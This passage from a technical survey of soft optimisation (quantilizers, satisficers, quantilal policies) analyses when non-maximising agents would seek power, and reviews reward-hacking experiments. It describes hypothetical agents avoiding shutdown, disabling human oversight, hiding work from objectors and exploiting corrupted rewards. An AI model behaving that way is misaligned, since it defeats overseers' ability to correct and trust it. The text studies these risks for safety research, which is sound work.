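Boltzmann choice is a soft form of maximising. With T = 1, the Pac-Man agent survives 0.7% of the time when death is worth 10, 99.3% of the time when death is worth 5, and almost always when death is worth 0. The average survival rate across the three cases is again two thirds.

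Turner and Tadepalli also prove the result for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Heitzig doubted such a general claim because he suspected that it assumed a uniformly random choice. The proof doesn't assume this, since it covers maximisers too. However, it leaves out the agents Heitzig recommends, which use separate safety criteria to choose among the plans that hit a target. Those criteria depend on what a plan does as well as on its expected utility.

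The condition on quantilizers, that the base distribution is uniform, excludes most of the cases that make quantilizing attractive. A uniform distribution over everything an agent could bring about isn't one to trust, because it makes disasters as likely as ordinary results. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a weaker condition is enough, namely that every option in the larger set is at least as probable as every option in the smaller one. Human behaviour may well fail to meet even this condition, because people rarely do the things that would give them great power.

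Suppose the base distribution lets people switch the agent off 98% of the time, and the agent has two ways of avoiding shutdown, each with a base probability of 1%. If we again assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in all six orders, we get the following results:

| q | Orders favouring shutdown | Orders favouring avoidance | Average chance of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 10% |
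| 0.03 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4 | 67% |

A 0.1-quantilizer favours shutdown whatever the order, but a 0.01-quantilizer behaves exactly like a maximiser. So a quantilizer can avoid the tendency to gain power, but only if the base distribution makes gaining power rare and *q* isn't too small.

### From permutations to trained agents

Changing an agent's goals can make it seek power only if the agent is capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects items from connected rooms. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave for a sword if we swap the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will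 be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents that seek power under most settings.

This step from counting utility functions to predicting an agent's behaviour is the weakest part of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had them the other way round. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three quarters of the permutations favour a crime, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. For the same reason, an agent that has learned reasonable values from reasonable training doesn't have them just by luck.

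Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so we could make agents safe by adding Dreamland to their environment. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat these states as more or less the same, we can no longer infer much from the number of states. The satisficer's result is just as sensitive to how we divide up outcomes. If we split Pac-Man's death into three different deaths, the average chance of survival falls from two thirds to two fifths.

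Turner has changed his mind about what such arguments show. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that counting possible goals provides almost no evidence about what training will produce. He mainly targets the argument that AI systems will scheme against their developers because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. But he also calls his own two papers on power-seeking irrelevant counting arguments, and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on such theorems.

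He borrows a comparison from another essay, in which a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the functions that fit the examples but fail on other pairs vastly outnumber those that add correctly. If training picked a function at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. In practice it generalises, because training favours some functions over others.

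One reader of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replied that the usual defenders of counting arguments don't endorse counting functions in this way. Another doubted that its description of training as light fine-tuning on human feedback still fitted the models of the time, which probably also had a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. Turner explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and he does worry about people giving AI agents large-scale projects. His reassurance therefore doesn't cover the systems for which people propose satisficing and quantilizing, though his criticism of the counting argument still applies to them.

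In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the original idea. He considers expected-utility maximisers whose goals are unknown, so we have no reason to think they value one outcome more than another. Such an agent is more likely to choose a situation that offers every lottery another offers, and more. But many situations can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them and leave the rest equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 25%, with the others at 8.3% each. If only one outcome is bad, the agent should rule it out, but if only one is good, it should make that one more likely. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't tell which choice gives it more power in any sense that would predict its behaviour.

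Near-absolute power is different, because it is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney expects it to tempt most maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or the costs of seeking it are high. A satisficer should therefore have less reason to seek power if it can meet its threshold without it. But it also has less reason to avoid power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.95 without power and 1 with it, but getting power costs 0.08. A maximiser would not seek power, because it would end up with only 0.92. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 may accept either option.

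*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a cost that doesn't depend on an agent's goal, is similarly cautious about the theorem. It notes that the result concerns tendencies across possible goals, not any particular agent, and says it is an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. The theorem is still useful for comparing decision rules. If designers fear that training will produce the wrong goals, they can't assume that adding a threshold will make the agent less likely to seek power.

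### When people object to a modest goal

The critic's objection to Heitzig's project is another argument that non-maximisers may seek power, and it doesn't rely on counting. The critic argued that an agent with a limited paper-clip target could still conflict with people. If they might shut it down, its surest way to succeed may be to remove their ability to interfere. The critic concluded that quantilizing is a dead end, because an agent can take a goal much too far without taking it to its extreme.

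An agent that maximises its chance of reaching the target has a reason to resist human control, because it gains from any reduction in the risk of interference. Whether a satisficer has a reason to resist depends on how likely people are to interfere. Suppose a plan succeeds 95% of the time if nobody stops it, and the agent needs a 90% chance of success. If there is a 3% chance that people will stop it, the plan still succeeds about 92% of the time, so the agent has no need to resist them. If the chance is 20%, success falls to 76%, which is below the threshold. The only acceptable plans may then be ones that disable human control, so a threshold gives the least protection when people object most strongly.

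The critic's conclusion is too strong for quantilizers. People very rarely disable oversight, so the 1/q limit keeps this rare for the agent too, even if the agent expects strong opposition. But milder resistance is more common. If 5% of ordinary plans involve hiding the work from people who might object, and these plans have the highest scores, a 0.05-quantilizer always hides its work.

A goal also doesn't determine how much an agent will do to achieve it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Tarsney adds that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and everyone would go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has the power to decide what the group orders. Power leads to conflict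 when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. So an agent with a modest goal could avoid conflict by giving up its goal when people object.

Heitzig's reply, that a system should refuse such tasks, relies on something similar. He thinks an AI system's goals come from the tasks people give it, so a conflict over paper clips is ultimately a conflict between people. For the most powerful systems, something like a human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects such a jury to reject almost every maximising goal and to accept mainly limited targets. This is the best answer to the objection, but it works only if the system recognises a conflict before it acts and the jury understands the plan. Heitzig acknowledges that researchers have yet to find a design that reliably rejects such tasks.

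## How far the quantilizer's guarantee reaches

A quantilizer's 1/q limit covers a single choice, but an agent with a job to do makes many.

### Ten choices in a row

Suppose the agent quantilizes afresh at each of T steps. Each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and these factors multiply, so for a whole sequence

Q(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ γ(a₁, …, a_T) / qᵀ

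If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T = 10 steps with q = 0.1, it may follow some sequences of actions ten billion times as often as people do. If it ranks complete ten-step plans and quantilizes once, the factor stays at 10.

For example, suppose a repair has ten steps, each with a safety check that people skip one time in ten. Skipping saves time and scores well. The machine still works after a few missed checks, but it explodes if someone misses all ten, which people do once in ten billion repairs. An agent that quantilizes at each step with q = 0.1 skips every check and causes an explosion every time, but an agent that quantilizes over complete plans with the same q causes one at most once in a billion repairs.

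Things are very different if the costs simply add up. Suppose each skipped check does 1 unit of damage, whatever happens at the other steps. People then do 1 unit of damage per repair on average, and the agent that quantilizes at each step does 10, which is only ten times as much. In general, if one step's choice doesn't affect the situation or the costs at later steps, then

E_Q[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ E_γ[c₁ + … + c_T] / q

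Taylor warned that it can be dangerous to assume that the costs of separate actions add up. She imagined a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that gives each choice a 50% chance. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the trades encoded a hostile AI system, the result would be catastrophic, yet each trade would be only twice as likely as under the base distribution. Ordinary quantilizing probably wouldn't produce that program, since the scores concern share prices. But someone who assumed that costs add up would conclude that a system that did produce it was only twice as costly as random trading.

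Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this mistake but gives up a lot of performance. If the ten steps were pieces of useful work that people do well one time in ten, an agent that quantilizes at each step would do all ten well, while one that quantilizes over complete plans would do an average of 2.8 well, compared with 1 for people. To keep the overall factor at 10 while choosing step by step, the agent would need a *q* of about 0.79 at each step, so it would reject only the worst fifth of its options.

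An agent can keep the guarantee for complete plans and still choose its actions one at a time. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) suggests drawing the first action with the probability it has among the acceptable plans, then the second with its probability given the first, and so on. Suppose the agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 0.125, the acceptable pairs are those that add up to at least 1.5. If the agent draws 0.75 first, its second number must be at least 0.75. The average score is about 1.67, compared with 1.875 for an agent that quantilizes each number separately, but no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with 64 times. These probabilities are hard to calculate for a real task. A reader doubted that plans often split up so neatly,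 and Gillen hopes that approximate methods will be good enough.

### Kosoy's quantilal policy

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilizing to Markov decision processes, where an agent's choices affect the situations it meets later. Her version assumes the designers know the transition probabilities and trust a reference policy σ, such as human behaviour. The true reward in state *s* is R(s) − k · P(s), where R is the proxy reward and P is an unknown penalty. The penalty is never negative and averages at most 1 under σ, so *k* is again the limit on the average hidden harm from ordinary behaviour. The *quantilal* policy is the one with the highest guaranteed reward across all such penalties.

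Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state that π visits most often compared with the reference policy. The quantilal policy therefore maximises

Σₛ Z_π(s) · R(s) − k · maxₛ [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)]

The largest ratio plays the same role as 1/q does for a single choice. If π enters a state that the reference policy never enters, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

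Suppose a warehouse robot can divide its time freely between aisles, a ramp and a loading bay, which yield rewards of 1, 2 and 4. People spend 50%, 40% and 10% of their time in these places, and *k* is 0.5.

| Policy | Aisles | Ramp | Bay | Proxy reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.7 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Quantilal | 0 | 80% | 20% | 2.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
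| Maximising | 0 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 10 | −1 |

Here the quantilal policy is a 0.5-quantilizer over places. Usually the agent can't divide its time so freely. For example, the robot might have to cross the aisles to reach the bay. The policy then no longer corresponds to a top fraction of anything.

Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time (a Markov policy), so the agent never needs to remember its history. With an ordinary discount factor, the state alone is enough. Optimal policies have the same properties, but a quantilal policy generally has to choose at random. Kosoy first showed that an algorithm can approximate a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then proved that an algorithm can also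 compute one exactly in polynomial time. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximising when the agent has a correct model of its environment.

The guarantee still assumes that each penalty belongs to a single state and that penalties add up over time. The repair example fits this if the state includes the number of checks skipped so far. The agent then treats "all ten skipped" as a state that people almost never reach, and avoids it accordingly. The trading example fits only if the state includes the whole record of trades. A million trades have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible records, which is too many for an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states.

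### A few bits of choice

One critic considers quantilizing a failure because, in practice, it is equivalent to an optimiser with limited output, which MIRI had already found unsatisfactory. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so *n* bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ plans. The critic claims that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well as an optimiser that finds the best plan it can describe in *n* bits, give or take a fixed number of bits.

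If any plan that takes *n* bits to describe has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, the best such plan fills about that fraction of the distribution by itself, so a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ only chooses plans that score at least as well. In the other direction, a computer can generate a numbered list of plans drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so a list a few times 2ⁿ entries long probably contains one. The optimiser can specify that plan by its number, which takes about *n* bits.

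By this measure, a 0.1-quantilizer has about 3.3 bits of choice, and one with a *q* of one in a million has about 20. If the quantilizer chooses among complete plans, this number stays the same however long the plans are. Suppose a task needs 20 independent decisions and people get each one right half the time. They succeed about once in a million attempts, so the agent needs about 20 bits to be sure of success. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at every step gets another 3.3 bits each time. After 100 steps that adds up to 332 bits, enough for a message of about 41 characters or a short piece of code.

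The equivalence helps show how much control an agent has, but it doesn't show that quantilizing fails. Readers pointed out that the critic's base distribution contains plans of every kind, whereas a quantilizer can start from human behaviour. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts succeeds every time if successful attempts score higher than failed ones. It is equivalent to an imitator of humans plus a powerful optimiser that can contribute only two bits. Nearly all random motor commands would fail to make coffee, so a quantilizer starting from them would need an extremely small *q*.

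The argument also compares only scores, not hidden harms. With a fixed list, the optimiser always picks the same plan, so the 1/q limit doesn't hold for it.

### How to divide up the actions

The critic's first assumption, that short descriptions are more probable, makes the result depend on the language the designers use to describe plans. A plan that takes 10 bits in one language and 30 in another would be about a million times as probable in the first. A uniform distribution has a similar problem. If the list has one harmless and one harmful action, each has a 50% chance, but if the designers list the harmful action in nine versions, its chance rises to 90%. Frequencies from real behaviour don't have this problem, because the nine versions share whatever probability the action had before.

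Even when the base distribution uses the frequencies of human actions, the description of each action has to cover everything the agent controls. Suppose people send an email in 20% of cases, and one email in a million manipulates its reader into a disastrous act. If the designers treat the complete text as the action, a 0.1-quantilizer sends such an email with a probability of at most two in a million per choice. If they treat "send an email" as the action and let another program optimise the wording, every email may be manipulative. The 1/q limit still holds, but it applies only to how often the quantilizer sends emails.

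The base probabilities also depend on how much information the designers' model contains about the situation. A very good model of one person might predict with 99% confidence what that person will do next. All the other actions together have 1% of the probability, so a 0.1-quantilizer takes the predicted action at least 90% of the time, however badly it scores. A cruder model would spread its probability more widely and give the agent more choice, but part of that spread would come from gaps in the model rather than from variation in what people do.

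### When most successful plans are harmful

Stuart Armstrong analysed when quantilizing works by imagining a plot of every action's score against its hidden cost. In the favourable case, most actions have low scores and low costs, a few have higher scores and still low costs, and far fewer have the highest scores and enormous costs. The four-action example has this pattern, and in both, quantilizing can fail if *q* is too large or too small. If every high score instead requires a high cost, no choice of *q* helps, and Armstrong attributes the failure to the score.

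Armstrong also considered choosing among actions whose scores are within some percentage of the highest. This excludes mediocre actions more reliably, but it is more likely to leave only harmful ones, as it does in the four-action example. The design works better when the designers know the highest possible score. Armstrong's example is an agent with a utility of 1 for making one paperclip and nothing for making more. The designers leave it manipulator arms and simple machinery for melting and stretching steel. They could carry out a safe plan themselves with this equipment, so they know at least one exists. Armstrong expects that there are many similar safe plans.

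That doesn't establish how common safe plans are among all the plans that work. Kwa, in *The murderous shortcut*, points out that a quantilizer isn't enough if most plans that meet a goal are unsafe, and presents a simple game in which a harmful shortcut becomes more likely as the task gets longer. We can see how this might happen if an honest attempt needs T correct decisions, each with a 50% chance, while one attempt in a thousand uses a shortcut that always works. A quantilizer that keeps just the successful plans uses the shortcut in the following share of cases:

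| Decisions needed, T | Honest success | Shortcut | Quantilizer's chance of using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The 1/*q* limit holds in every row, but in the last row *q* is about one in a thousand, so the limit allows the agent to use the shortcut nearly every time. Kwa therefore considers giving the agent a separate aversion to unsafe actions, for instance by training it on human feedback.

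### Discarding the very top

If exploits have the highest scores, one obvious remedy is to discard the top of the ranking. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Altair (2023) asked why an agent shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th. In the four-action example, sampling between those percentiles gives a true value of 8 every time, while the 0.1-quantilizer averages −2.08. This is because D and a little of C fall in the discarded 1%, and the remaining 9% is all C.

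AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent of a quantilizer's distribution?* concludes that doing so would probably make a real system safer, but that nobody can prove it without further assumptions. Sampling from the top 10% with the top 1% removed still guarantees that no action becomes more than 1/0.09, or about 11.1, times as likely as under the base distribution. That is slightly worse than the 0.1-quantilizer's factor of 10, and the average score is lower too. The benefit depends entirely on the worst errors being at the very top. This is a reasonable assumption about exploits, but the designers also have to discard enough. If exploits made up the top 2% of the ranking, removing the top 1% would leave half of them in.

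Always taking the action at the 99th percentile gives up the guarantee, but it could still be the right choice if the designers know enough about the score. In a reply to Altair, Gillen considers a score that equals true value plus a heavy-tailed error. If the designers know how both are distributed, they can calculate the best percentile and have the agent always take the action there. But small mistakes about the distributions can change the best percentile a great deal. His team's *AISC team report* (2023) covers further variations on the quantilizer.

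### Setting q from measured errors

Taylor's guarantee requires an estimate of the average hidden cost, and Gillen proposes getting it by testing the proxy. His method uses a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on how wrong a learned model is on average in new cases of the same kind as its test cases. The proxy in his version is a probability distribution φ over possible utility functions, so it includes its own uncertainty. If V(π) is the true utility of policy π, between 0 and 1, the bound is

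E_γ[−log φ(V(π) | π)] ≤ B

A small B means that, for ordinary policies, the proxy usually gives a high probability density to the true utility. The log term can be negative, so Gillen adds a constant C that makes it at least zero. The usual proof then applies, and the average error under the agent's own choices is at most (B + C)/q. The agent considers every utility function consistent with this limit and picks the mix of policies with the highest average utility in the worst case. The agent can therefore optimise harder when the proxy is more reliable.

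In Gillen's small simulations, his method sometimes produces an ordinary quantilizer and sometimes a rule that excludes the highest-scoring policies because their proxy scores are too uncertain. Excluding those policies is therefore correct under his assumptions. Taylor had already proved that if the designers know only the average distance between the score and the true value, the best rule is always a quantilizer.

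In the four-action example, the designers could use test results to set *q* with a simpler calculation. Suppose they know that no action's hidden cost exceeds 1,100, and they find no errors in 3,000 actions drawn from the base distribution. If the average hidden cost were above 1.1, the chance of finding no errors would be less than about 5%. Taking 1.1 as *k* makes 0.5 the best choice of *q*. If they had tested only 1,000 actions and found no errors, the limit would be 3.3, and the agent should just imitate people. The calculation depends on a maximum harm, which Gillen assumes by fixing utilities between 0 and 1.

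The tests must also reveal true values, and people who rate outcomes may miss the harms that matter most. One reader worried that designers will always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little more. Gillen agrees but thinks the temptation may be weaker when *q* is calculated instead of guessed. Another reader made the more basic point that almost any way of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some worst case. A proof of optimality is therefore a reason to use a rule only if the proof's assumptions about the errors fit the actual task.

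### Good outcomes that people rarely reach

One of the replies to Altair accepts that discarding the top is fine for an agent that stacks blocks, but not for one that should cure cancer. Nobody has cured cancer, so the designers want something very unlikely under the base distribution, and they can't also restrict the agent to likely actions. They could have the agent take a 99th-percentile action at every step, but if the steps are independent, people would do that well at 100 steps in a row only once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts, so the whole plan would be far less likely than a 99th-percentile plan.

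Gillen has narrower tasks in mind, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematics problem, and hopes that agents that do these safely will help researchers find a more lasting solution. Dividing a large project into such tasks could make rare results achievable. Suppose a cure needs ten advances, and a research team has an independent one-in-ten chance of making each. A 0.1-quantilizer choosing among complete research programmes would find the cure at most once in a billion attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each stage separately would make all ten advances.

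This is the same calculation as for the ten skipped safety checks. The expected harm stays within ten times the ordinary level if each stage's harm depends only on that stage. That is more plausible if people examine the results and contain any damage before the next stage begins. If the harm comes from the combination of stages, the factor can again be ten billion. The scores and base probabilities are the same in both cases, so the designers need other information to tell how the stages interact.

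## Tests in reinforcement learning with flawed rewards

Designers of a real system usually can't observe the true reward, so they can't directly check how well a quantilizer would do. In a small simulated task, researchers can write both the proxy and the true reward, train an agent on the proxy, and measure how much true reward it collects. The first such tests of quantilizing date from 2017 and 2019. They are dated by the field's standards, with simple tasks and old learning algorithms, and most later work has tested related methods instead.

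### A tile with a false reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Their model is an MDP in which every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if the two differ. They measure worst-case regret relative to an agent that knows the true rewards from the start.

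If the observed reward may be corrupt in any state and in any way, no agent can do well in every possible world. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 for baking cakes. Both readings may be right, or the sensor may invert rewards, so that the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.8 for the cakes. The robot behaves the same way in both worlds because it sees the same readings. Its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the highest possible regret.

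They therefore assume that at most a fraction *f* of the states are corrupt. To make the task easier still, they assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common, with at least half of the states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on.

A maximiser can still do almost as badly as possible, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. An agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence can do just as badly. It can't find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state it estimates to have the highest true reward, and that estimate may be based on a false observed reward.

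The quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one with equal probability from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. This makes it both a satisficer and a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every state the same probability.

At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − δ). Otherwise the agent gets at least δ at every step. Its regret per step is therefore at most

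1 − δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

Raising the threshold increases the reward from honest states but leaves fewer of them among the candidates. The best choice is δ = 1 − √f, which limits regret to 1 − (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the agent's regret is at most about 0.06. A maximiser's regret can be close to 1 under the same assumptions.

Choosing at random helps because false rewards tend to be where a maximiser would go. Everitt and colleagues note that random choice would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

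It also matters whether the agent samples states or actions. Suppose 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state. An agent that explores by adding some randomness to its choice of action, as many learning algorithms do, would still spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent samples states, so it has an even chance of ending up in the good one. As with any uniform base distribution, though, the result depends on how the designers divide up the world.

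In most tasks, an agent can't collect a high reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that samples from high-scoring policies that get their reward from different states. If it sampled from all the high-scoring policies, many of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state. The researchers consider this agent unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee is usually weak because an agent that has to travel between rewarding states gets little reward from any one of them.

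They are more hopeful about cases like a well-known boat-racing game, where an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer could probably give up the extra score and choose from a large range of winning policies.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" recommends giving the agent a second source of information where possible. A robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is valuable, and a faulty sensor in the shower wouldn't affect the answer. With enough of these cross-checks, an agent can learn the true rewards, so quantilizing is mainly useful when cross-checks aren't available.

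The simulations used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the remaining tiles were worth 0.1 each. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning was the maximiser, and softmax Q-learning chose actions by the softer Boltzmann rule.

| Agent | True reward, 1 goal tile | True reward, 2 goal tiles | True reward, 4 goal tiles |
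|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of about 0.92 and almost no true reward. The quantilizing agents had similar observed rewards but much higher true rewards in most settings.

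All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agents should all choose among the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt tile. An even choice among these would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these averages. With one goal, the agents with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 did worse by much more than chance can explain, so they evidently weren't choosing evenly. The paper doesn't explain why.

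Results also vary widely around these averages, because an agent that settles on one tile gets either about 0.9 or almost nothing. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, an agent that picks among them uniformly at random still ends on the corrupt tile in a fifth of runs.

When one tile in 25 is corrupt, the theory recommends a threshold of 0.8 and guarantees regret of at most 0.36. With one goal tile, the agent fell short of the best possible reward by 0.85. The theorem assumes that high rewards are much more common than they are in this grid, so the result doesn't contradict it. The result shows how much the guarantee depends on good options greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

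### Hidden benefits as well as hidden harms

A uniform distribution over tiles contains no information about what people would do. Carey used human demonstrations as the base distribution, and also studied proxies that can underestimate an action's value as well as overestimate it.

In this version, an action's true reward is its proxy reward U plus a hidden reward I, which covers everything the designers left out. A negative hidden reward is what the earlier proof called a hidden cost. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their average hidden reward is at least −k:

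E_D[I] ≥ −k

where E_D is the average over the demonstrations. This puts a number on the earlier requirement that the demonstrations supply whatever the score leaves out.

The rule with the best guarantee depends on how far the hidden reward can go in each direction:

| Limits on hidden reward | Best rule | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
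| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximising or imitating | The higher of max U − c and E_D[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | E_D[U] − k |

When *c* is zero, the first row is Taylor's result. If some actions have hidden benefits, others can be more harmful without changing the average for the demonstrations, so the quantilizer's guarantee gets weaker. This changes the best choice of *q* in the same way as adding *c* to *k*. In the four-action example, *k* is 1.1 and the best choice of *q* is 0.5. If any action could have a hidden benefit of 0.2, imitating people would already be safer.

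In the second row, one of the two extremes is better than anything in between. Suppose every action in the example is worth at least its score minus 50, with no upper limit. Always taking D then guarantees at least 50, while imitation guarantees only about 4.2. If an action can be worth up to 1,100 less than its score, D may be worth −1,000, so imitation is better.

A 0.5-quantilizer does badly here because it never takes A, which people take half the time. An adversary can give A a hidden benefit of 50 and each of the other actions a hidden loss of 50. These cancel out in the demonstrations, which therefore still count as adequate. But the quantilizer gets only the losses, and its average falls from about 6.6 to −43.4.

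If nothing limits the hidden rewards, the adversary can make both numbers arbitrarily large. Any agent that takes one action more often than people do must take another less often, and either change can cause unlimited losses, so only exact imitation is safe. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where the designers' reward leaves out mainly harms. In open-ended tasks, ordinary behaviour may also have large benefits that nobody thought to score, and imitation is then the better choice under the theory.

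### Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball

Carey tested the idea by changing the rewards in three standard reinforcement learning tasks: Mountain Car, in which a car has to get out of a valley between two hills; Hopper, which uses a simulated one-legged robot; and Video Pinball, an Atari game.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
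| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

For each task, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction *q*. The plotted results use *q* values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the description of the methods gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

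The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximisers in all three tasks. But the maximisers had no demonstrations, so this result may only show that demonstrations are useful when the proxy is bad. Imitation is the fairer comparison, and quantilizing clearly beat it only in Hopper with *q* = 0.01. Larger values of *q* did not substantially improve results in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

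The clear gain came in Hopper, which is nearly the opposite of what the theorems might lead us to expect. Quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because that is the only one of the tasks where the hidden reward has an upper limit. The hidden reward there is a penalty that can never be positive.

One reason is that the guarantee covers the worst hidden reward the assumptions allow, while the experiments used one particular hidden reward. In Hopper, ranking demonstrations by the proxy, how far the robot leaned forward, happened to select better ones, because people who made the robot lean further also tended to keep it going for longer. A maximiser goes far beyond the range where that relationship holds.

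The trained networks also only approximated a quantilizer. In Video Pinball, lowering *q* didn't clearly raise even the game score, which was used to rank the demonstrations, so the networks had evidently not learned to reproduce the best games. Too little data may be part of the reason, because the top hundredth of 380 games is only about four, compared with about 38 demonstrations in Hopper.

The Hopper agents also differed from a quantilizer in that they averaged the movements to which the network gave high probability, instead of drawing one at random. If demonstrators sometimes push a joint forward and sometimes back, the average is to leave it still, which perhaps none of them did. The 1/q limit doesn't cover such an action. The Hopper result is therefore good evidence that imitating selected demonstrations can work, but weak evidence for the quantilizer's safety guarantee.

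### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

Later researchers have mostly used a different method to keep an agent near trusted behaviour. They subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the agent departs from that behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) develop a theory of this method and test it in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy produces. For example, when people drive normally, high average speeds go with short journey times, so speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

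The penalty uses a measure called the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = E_base[ρ²] − 1

Here ρ is how often the agent is in a given state and takes a given action, divided by how often the base policy does so, and E_base is the average over the base policy's behaviour. The agent maximises its proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². In theory, the penalty should be larger when the proxy correlates less strongly with the true reward.

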